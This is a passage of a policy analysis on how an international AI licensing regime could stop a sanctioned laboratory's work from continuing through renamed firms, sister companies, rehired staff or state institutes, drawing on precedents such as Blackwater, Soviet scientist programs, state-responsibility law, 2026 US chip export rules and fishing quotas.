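Blackwater, an American company that guarded US diplomats in Iraq, shows how staff can move after a government refuses a license. On September 16, 2007, its guards opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square, killing at least 14 civilians, or 17 by other accounts. In January 2009 Iraq refused the company an operating license, using a power it had gained in an agreement with the United States two months earlier. Blackwater soon renamed itself Xe but still did not get a license, and the State Department gave the embassy contract to Triple Canopy, another American firm, from May 7.

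Triple Canopy had just over a month to replace guards whose jobs required security clearances. That April, the New York Times reported in an article reprinted in CorpWatch's *IRAQ* that "many if not most" of Blackwater's guards would stay on under the new firm. The State Department could not confirm this, but a spokesman told Stars and Stripes that staff often stay when a contractor changes. Leaked embassy cables described by Raw Story (2011) later confirmed that many had stayed.

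| Date | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | About 1,000 | Everyone Blackwater employed in Iraq |
| April 2009 | 600 | Its armed guards in Baghdad |
| January 2010 | Several hundred | Former Blackwater staff at Triple Canopy |
| January 2010 | Dozens | Former Blackwater staff at DynCorp, another contractor |
| February 2010 | 250 | Former Blackwater staff whom Iraq ordered to leave |

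The cables make it likely that a large part of the force moved, but they don't establish that most of the 600 did. "Several hundred" is imprecise and may include people who were not guards.

Iraq at first accepted this. A spokesman for its Interior Ministry said it did not matter who the guards were, as long as they and their company obeyed Iraqi law. That changed after December 31, 2009, when an American judge dismissed the charges against five guards over the shooting. The ministry asked Triple Canopy to certify that it employed nobody who had worked for Blackwater, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Baghdad (2010). In February the ministry gave 250 people a week to leave. The Christian Science Monitor's *Blackwater security contractors ordered out of Iraq* reports that the order targeted people who had worked for Blackwater in the fall of 2007.

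The refusal had some effect. Blackwater lost a contract worth about a billion dollars, and a Western diplomat said the guards were already working under less aggressive rules. If the company's management was mostly to blame for the shooting, putting the same guards under new managers may have been a reasonable remedy. But the separation ended in 2014, when the two firms came under one owner, Constellis, and its Triple Canopy subsidiary won the Baghdad embassy work again in 2022, as Edwards (2022) reported.

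Iraq could eventually remove the guards because they were foreigners who needed its permission to stay, but most of Lab A's researchers would be citizens of the country protecting them. Of Iraq's demands, the certificate would transfer best, because a regulator could make a successor's license depend on a truthful list of everyone it had hired from Lab A.

### Finding the people who moved

The Atlantic Council's study of the spyware market found founders and staff resurfacing at new firms, and the Council advises governments to monitor individuals as well as companies. Governments would track the officers, controlling owners and named beneficiaries of restricted firms, so that a new company name would not be taken as proof that a firm is clean. Exporters could manage this because they would have to check only a few people per firm. But the tracking would probably have missed the move to Triple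 Canopy, which hired Blackwater's guards without needing Blackwater's owners or officers. Lab A's sister company could hire staff the same way.

Scher proposes ways to learn about the researchers themselves. They are meant for a treaty that bans some AI research outright, but would also help after a revocation:

- **Interviews.** Inspectors would ask researchers whether they had done forbidden work. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility.
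- **Whistleblowers.** Secure, anonymous channels would come with rewards. The model is an American securities program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families.
- **Signed attestations.** Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly declare that no forbidden research was under way or planned.

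Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He says attestations are inexpensive but admits they would not work against a highly competent adversary. Lab A's government could order five people to sign, but a false statement would give a later defector something specific to disprove.

Interviews have a similar weakness. To prevent misconduct by inspectors, Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview. In Lab A's case, the overseer would be an official of the government protecting the lab. Inspectors would learn more from researchers who had already left the country. The reward scheme would also need a fund created in advance by the member states, because revoking a license produces no fine from which to pay an informant.

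### Paying people to do other work

After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, so they decided to pay the scientists for peaceful research. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create a science center in Moscow, and a second center followed in Ukraine. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day tax-free for work on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety, while the average Russian earned about $4.

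An early review, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), judged the Moscow center good for international security. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) found the projects well supervised but their reach limited. About 6,500 senior scientists, 9 to 22 percent of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000, worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Three-quarters of them spent 100 days or less on the projects that year. Nobody monitored what they did the rest of the time, and the agreements let them continue weapons research at their own institutes. The program did not reach scientists at four biological institutes under Russia's defense ministry, which never submitted a proposal.

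The best evidence that the payments worked comes from a survey of more than 600 Russian scientists by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 12 percent of those who had received Western grants would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. The difference is large, but the scientists who won grants may have had better prospects anyway, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. The nuclear ministry also kept Ball and Gerber out of its institutes.

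Money meant to draw staff away from an organization can also help sustain it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payment records for about 6,450 people in a related US Energy Department program. More than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

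Lab A's researchers would cost far more than the Soviet scientists did. If each of the 600 expected $1 million a year, paying them all would cost $600 million annually, almost twice the $328.5 million that all donors put into projects at the two science centers from 1994 to March 2001. The Soviet scientists were available because their government had stopped paying them properly, while Lab A's government would compete for the lab's staff. Other laboratories might also notice that a violation had brought their rivals generous foreign grants.

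A smaller program would make more sense. Member states could offer jobs and visas to any of Lab A's researchers who wanted to leave, and pay only those who came. Each departure would weaken the successor, and some of the researchers would bring information. The jobs should be full-time and outside Lab A's country, since the part-time projects in Russia left the scientists in their old institutes.

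### Fairness to employees

The obvious complaint about binding people is that it punishes employees for what their employer did. Iraq ordered guards to leave because of whom they had worked for in 2007, whether or not they had been at Nisour Square. Most of Lab A's researchers might have known nothing about the violation.

The regulator could answer this by banning only people who had ordered the violation, knowingly carried it out or hidden it, after giving each a hearing. Everyone else would only have to report where they worked. But if 30 of the 600 were responsible, the sister company could still hire the other 570. Personal bans can deter managers from breaking the rules, but they would take little capability away from a state unless the regulator banned innocent people too.

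Limits on work and travel also conflict with human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country, although states may restrict it by law where national security requires. Scientists may be more tolerant of such limits than expected, since most of those in Ball and Gerber's survey favored controls on weapons researchers working abroad. Governments can also impose such limits abruptly. In June 2026, the United States cut off access to two of Anthropic's models even for the company's own foreign employees.

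An AI regime has a practical reason to avoid travel bans. Lab A's government would want to keep the team together, and a ban on working abroad would help it do so. The regulator should restrict which jobs people may take in unlicensed laboratories but leave them free to join a licensed laboratory in any country.

### Researchers under state orders

A researcher the state transfers to a military institute may have no real choice, since refusing could mean prison. Scher suggests that world leaders declare participation in forbidden research a serious offense even when a superior orders it. That might deter officials in countries that intend to comply, but in Lab A's case the government itself would be giving the orders.

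Under the Nuremberg principles of international criminal law, a superior's order does not excuse a crime if the person had a genuine moral choice. Those principles concern atrocities, though, and few courts would treat an unlicensed training run the same way. Foreign prosecutors also could not easily arrest the researchers. It would be fairer to penalize only the officials who gave the order and to promise researchers immunity if they reported it. In a project that employs 600 people, any of them could inform, and even a few informants would be valuable.

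### When AI systems do the research

All of these rules assume that people do the research. Scher reports that in 2026 frontier companies were working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. Humans remained important, but he expected AI to do substantially more of this work within several years. By the time a treaty took effect, AI systems might do a large share of AI research, or all of it.

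AI systems would weaken a personnel rule even before they replaced the last researcher. If AI let each person do the work of ten, Lab A's government would need to find only 60 people with clean records instead of 600. It could choose the most loyal, which would also leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Much of the know-how that researchers now have would be in the models' weights, which the government could copy in an afternoon.

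Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Regulators could require chips to run only approved models, or scan what models are asked to do and flag forbidden research. But these measures work only on chips that inspectors already monitor. The nearest precedent, the software locks that publishers put on films and music, has a poor record. Scher also suggests preventing developers from building models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data. That would restrict future models, but not any capable ones that Lab A already had.

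People would still have to approve the budget, obtain the chips and authorize a training run, so licenses for those posts would keep more of their value than a register of every researcher. A developer should also have to report which AI systems do its research. If Lab A's main research model then appeared at the sister company, the regulator could treat the transfer like the hiring of a large part of Lab A's staff.

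## Binding the state

Lab A's government can replace the company, appoint new managers and, as AI takes over more of the research, do without many of the 600 researchers. The state itself would be much harder to replace, so a license could bind the state and keep the penalty for Lab A's violation in force no matter who does the work next.

The first reason to bind the state is that every successor entity needs a territory, because 100,000 chips have to sit on some country's land and draw power from its grid. Renting computing abroad moves the work to another country, which may also have signed the treaty. Even a data center in orbit would come under some government, since Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction over a space object to the state that registered it.

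The government of that territory can usually stop the work, if only by cutting the power. This is less certain for small projects, because a government might not know about a site with 1,000 chips. But a state fund owns a majority of Lab A, and the lab's data centers are too big for the government to miss.

A state also cannot easily become another state, and no government would go through the process to save a laboratory. Lab A's owners can register a new company in a day, but countries rarely dissolve, and other countries notice when they do. Serbia and Montenegro claimed Yugoslavia's seat at the United Nations in 1992, but the UN required a new application and did not admit the country until 2000.

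If this argument is right, the state should have the duty to keep an unlicensed developer from operating. The argument does not establish how heavy the penalty should be or give inspectors a new way to find a secret project.

### What a state answers for

International law already has rules on when someone's conduct counts as a state's own. The UN's International Law Commission collected them in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them.

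Under Article 4, the acts of state organs are acts of the state. A training run at a military institute would therefore be an act of the state, even if the institute exceeded its orders. Article 8 covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 adds conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became Iran's act once its leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages.

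The sister company is the difficult case. Under the Commission's commentary, a state is not responsible for what a company does just because it owns the company. Someone would have to show that the government used its ownership or control to bring about the particular result, in Lab A's case the unlicensed training run. Evidence of this would probably be in the government's own files.

A duty to prevent avoids most of that difficulty, as the International Court of Justice showed in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). The court found too little evidence that Serbia had directed the Bosnian Serb forces who committed genocide at Srebrenica, so the killings were not legally Serbia's acts. But Serbia had influence over those forces and did nothing to restrain them, so it had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide. A similar duty in an AI treaty would make Lab A's government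 responsible for tolerating the sister company, even if the government did not direct it. But the court awarded Bosnia no compensation, because it could not say that action by Serbia would have stopped the killing. An AI treaty should therefore specify the penalty for failing to prevent a violation.

The Outer Space Treaty is stricter still. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from a government. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, an American company, launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission. The company later agreed to pay the commission $900,000, even though it had launched from India. The treaty gave the United States a reason to act, because the country would have been responsible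 for any harm the satellites caused.

Nuclear safeguards show how much the wording of an agreement matters to inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only listed material and facilities, and India's 2006 plan for expanding its list left out eight of its 22 power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept agreements that cover all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory or under their control anywhere.

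A license held by a firm is like India's list in that the restriction does not cover a successor until someone adds the successor. A duty covering all frontier training in a country would apply to the successor from its first day.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of firms. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators met common standards and leave those regulators to deal with individual developers. Member states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs for making AI.

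Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could no longer add new services to the United States. A new name or parent company would not have helped an airline, because the FAA had judged the regulator. The Mexican government was able to fix the problem, and the restriction ended in September 2023.

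Certification would put similar pressure on Lab A's government. If the government let a sister company continue the work, every exporter in the country might suffer. However, the proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military institute.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar condition for hardware. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. This is plausible because many of the steps in making the chips can each be done by only one to three companies, whereas the goods under nuclear export controls each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Refusing new chips would not stop Lab A from using the 100,000 it already has, but it would hurt the lab more each year as those chips aged.

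The draft by Scher and colleagues puts the duty on states most directly, since each party must prevent banned work by anyone in its jurisdiction, including the state itself. Scher and colleagues say the purpose is to assure every party that the others are "not engaged in secret AI capabilities projects". Lab A's government would therefore be in breach whether a renamed company or a military institute did the banned training. Other states would have to prove only that the training had taken place, not that whoever did it was Lab A's successor.

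The draft's penalties include sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. The draft's weak point is that the United States and China would be the first two members of the council that governs the agreement, so either could have to judge its own laboratory.

### Rules that follow the headquarters

Two American export control measures of 2026 apply a state-based test to companies.

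On May 31, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that selling advanced AI chips requires a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, even if the buyer itself is located elsewhere. China's commerce ministry protested, but the requirement dated from November 2023. In *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026), trade lawyers described the guidance as mainly a clarification. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners.

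Companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them, and Liu reports that Chinese technology firms had turned to data centers in Southeast Asia. This was generally legal because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A US rule published in January 2026 already required some license applicants to list remote users by the headquarters of their ultimate parent (Federal Register, 2026).

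The rule that took effect on November 19 goes further. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export controls. An exporter now needs a license if it knows a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in the restricted countries. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that were already providing such computing have 90 days to obtain a license, which puts the deadline in February 2027.

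The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 rates about 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. At the efficiency assumed for Lab A, that many chips would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit applies to each data center, or to several that share work as one system, so a customer could still rent a little computing power from each of many unconnected sites.

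If Lab A's country were on the restricted list, this test would cover all four of its moves. After a name change, Lab A would still have its headquarters in the country, and so would the parent of its subsidiary. An ownership test based on Lab A's own shares would miss the sister company, but this test would cover it because its ultimate parent is the state fund. The military institute is in the country by definition. Exporters would not have to compare staff lists or ask whether anyone had intended to evade the rules.

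Moving the headquarters might work, and Manus shows how extensive such a move can be. The company makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In April 2025, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that Manus then moved to Singapore in July under pressure from the United States. It took its key staff with it, according to Fintech News Singapore (2026), and laid off employees in China. In December, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

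China treated Manus as still within its reach. In March 2026 it barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On April 27 the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale, and Meta complied. In a one-line statement, the agency said it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus" (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

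In October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese group Tencent. It had also considered incorporating a joint venture in China, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). By December the founders could travel again. Manus still had more than 100 employees in Singapore, but it was hiring developers in Beijing and working on a product for the Chinese market, as Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports.

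Under a simple headquarters test, Manus would probably have stopped counting as Chinese in the summer of 2025. Yet nine months later China could still reverse the company's sale, because it had power over the founders. A developer's address is therefore a poor guide to which government can start or stop its work. When a developer moves, an AI treaty could keep the old home state responsible for it until inspectors confirm that its managers, researchers and computers are beyond that government's control.

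Moving would also be much harder for Lab A than it was for Manus, which relied largely on other companies' models and so had no large stock of chips to move. Lab A would have to export 100,000 chips or find as many abroad. The state fund would also have to give up its majority, since otherwise the ultimate parent would still be in the home country. The government would then have lost most of what it wanted to protect.

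### A fixed number of licenses for each state

Withdrawing a country's certification would be a heavy penalty for one laboratory's violation, while revoking only the laboratory's license could let a successor entity obtain a new one. A compromise would give each state a fixed number of licenses to distribute among its developers. If the regime revoked one, the state could not reissue it to any applicant for a set term.

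These numbers are invented to illustrate the design. Lab A's country holds four licenses, one used by Lab A and three by private companies. Each allows 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations a year, about what Lab A's 100,000 chips can perform at the rate assumed earlier. When the regime revokes Lab A's license for two years, the country's annual allowance falls from 5 × 10²⁷ operations to 3.75 × 10²⁷.

Lab A would gain nothing by changing its name, because the country would have no free license to give it. A subsidiary or a sister company with a clean record could not get one either. The military institute would also need a license if the treaty omitted the military exemptions found in most AI rules. The regulator would never have to decide whether any of these was the same developer as Lab A.

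Fishing has a working version of this idea. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members, which divide them among their own boats. Under a 1996 rule for bluefin tuna and North Atlantic swordfish, if a member exceeds its limit, ICCAT deducts the excess from a later one. If the member exceeds its limit in two consecutive periods, ICCAT can deduct at least 125 percent of the excess and recommend trade restrictions. A country with a limit of 1,000 tonnes that caught 1,300 would have 700 tonnes the next time, or 625 at the higher rate. The deduction applies regardless of which boats caught the fish or whether their owners have since sold or renamed them.

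An AI regime could add such a deduction to the empty license, to apply if a successor trained without permission. Suppose one of Lab A's four possible successors runs both data centers for 161 days in the first year, the time the US Treasury took to sanction Grinex. It would perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the 125 percent rate, the country would lose about 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations from its next annual allowance.

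| Year | Allowance if no successor trains | Allowance if a successor trains for 161 days in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before revocation | 5.00 × 10²⁷ | 5.00 × 10²⁷ |
| Year 1 | 3.75 × 10²⁷ | 3.75 × 10²⁷ |
| Year 2 | 3.75 × 10²⁷ | 3.06 × 10²⁷ |
| Year 3 | 5.00 × 10²⁷ | 5.00 × 10²⁷ |

The deduction is the same for all four moves, but it is too small. Over the two years, the cheating country would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁶ fewer operations than an honest one. It would also perform some operations a year early, and in AI a year's lead may be worth far more than the lost computation. Catching a tuna too soon leaves at least one fewer to catch later, but a model trained too soon stays useful after the deduction. The deduction would have to be several times the excess, and the regulator would still have to forbid use of the model.

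Lab A's government could also press one of the three private companies to hire all 600 researchers and give them its chips. The country would still have lost a quarter of its allowance, but the team that broke the rules would be back at work. The regulator would therefore need to keep the managers responsible for the violation out of the other companies and control the use of Lab A's models.

Spare licenses cause another problem. If the country had been using only three of its four licenses, the sister company could take the unused one. Revocation should therefore reduce the number of licenses in use. States also should not be able to borrow licenses from allies unless the lender accepts responsibility for what the borrower does.

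Negotiators would also have to agree on how many licenses each state gets. Large AI powers would want numbers that matched their existing industries, and countries without an AI industry would object to being locked out. A state with a single license would lose its whole frontier industry after one violation, while a state with twenty would lose 5 percent. Dividing a small state's allowance among several smaller licenses would reduce this difference.

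Counting by state also fails if the regulated object can easily move to another state. In 1996 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) told its members to ban imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, where ships that ignored its rules were registered. A shipowner could avoid the ban by registering in a fourth country. A large data center cannot switch countries by re-registering, so counting by state suits AI better than fishing.

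### Russian athletes without a flag

Punishing a state achieves little if the penalty leaves the relevant capacity intact. In December 2019 the World Anti-Doping Agency banned Russia from major sporting events for four years over manipulated data from Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. The Court of Arbitration for Sport halved the ban a year later. Russian athletes who were not themselves suspended for doping could still compete. They competed at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 and the Beijing Winter Olympics in 2022 as "ROC", the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee, without the national flag or anthem.

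The ROC team won 71 medals in Tokyo, up from Russia's 56 in Rio de Janeiro in 2016, though nearly all of Russia's track and field athletes were absent from the Rio games. Russia kept its coaches, training centers and state funding. The penalty mainly took away the country's name and symbols, which is nearly the opposite of what a penalty for Lab A should do.

Sports officials had a good reason for this leniency, since banning everyone would have punished athletes who had never doped. Weightlifting was stricter for the Tokyo Olympics, even though this kept some innocent lifters at home. Countries with many doping cases could send as few as two lifters instead of the usual eight, so their federations could not restore the lost places by sending cleaner athletes.

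### Innocent firms and penalties nobody wants to use

Any penalty on a state falls partly on people who did nothing wrong. If Lab A's country lost its certification, the country's three private AI companies would lose business, and so would exporters who merely use AI. If the country instead had a fixed number of licenses, the three companies would keep theirs, and the main innocent victim would be a new developer that hoped to use the fourth. That is still unfair, but the new developer would have to wait two years instead of forever, and could meanwhile build products on other companies' models.

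Rules aimed at one state can also harm its neighbors. The November rule added license requirements for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempted many American companies operating there. Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. A treaty could limit this harm by counting only the computing that Lab A's country uses abroad and leaving the host country's own allowance untouched.

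Governments may also hesitate to use a penalty that does so much damage. The European Union has never fined a member for running an excessive deficit. In July 2016 its finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to correct their deficits, and the rules allowed fines of up to 0.2 percent of each country's economic output. Within a month the EU set both fines at zero, on the recommendation of the European Commission, which is responsible for enforcing the rules.

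This is a serious objection to withdrawing a whole country's certification, which would also harm its trading partners. An empty license is easier to impose because it is a smaller penalty, ends on a known date and leaves ordinary trade alone. The treaty could also make it automatic once inspectors had established the violation. Politics could still interfere, as it did with the EU's fines, which were meant to be nearly automatic, but the members would at least have to cancel the penalty openly.

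### Refusing to join, and leaving

A state that expects penalties may never sign a licensing treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous AI development has to cover every country, because countries that continued would catch up with those that stopped. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A licensing treaty has the same problem if Lab A's government can refuse to join. The other states would then have to rely on withholding chips and access to their markets.

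A state that has joined an agreement may later leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees this as partly an advantage, because governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave, and may cheat if they have no lawful way out. He recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on how quickly the fastest-built frontier data center so far was constructed. The notice would give the remaining members time to respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up.

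If Lab A kept working after its license was revoked, its data centers could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations during the four-month notice period, enough for 40 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty should therefore keep every revocation in force during that period, and should not count a revocation as an extraordinary circumstance. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty normally remains bound by obligations that arose before it left, so it would still owe any deduction it had already incurred.

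North Korea shows how little these rules may achieve against a government that no longer cares about them. It gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and announced that it needed only one more day to complete its withdrawal. The United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

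Suppliers could discourage withdrawal by selling chips only to states that agree to give them up if they withdraw while a penalty is in force. Other members would have trouble collecting the chips from a hostile government, but they could stop repairs, software updates and new deliveries at once. If the chips needed digital licenses that had to be renewed regularly, members could let those lapse as well. None of this would deter a state that made its own chips and expected to do well without foreign trade, and the states best able to leave also have the developers that matter most.

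### Finding a hidden project

Making the state responsible does not reveal where the chips are. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which required it to declare nuclear material throughout the country. But inspectors visited only declared sites, and they did not discover the extent of its secret weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

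A hidden military institute would pose the same problem for an AI treaty. Inspectors would still need satellites, chip records and informants to find it. A duty on the state would help mainly after they had found something, because an unlicensed training run would be a violation even if nobody could identify who carried it out. The state would also be responsible for missing chips. If Lab A's country could not account for 10,000 registered chips, the regulator could deduct the computing they might perform, about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations a year, from the national allowance until the chips were found.
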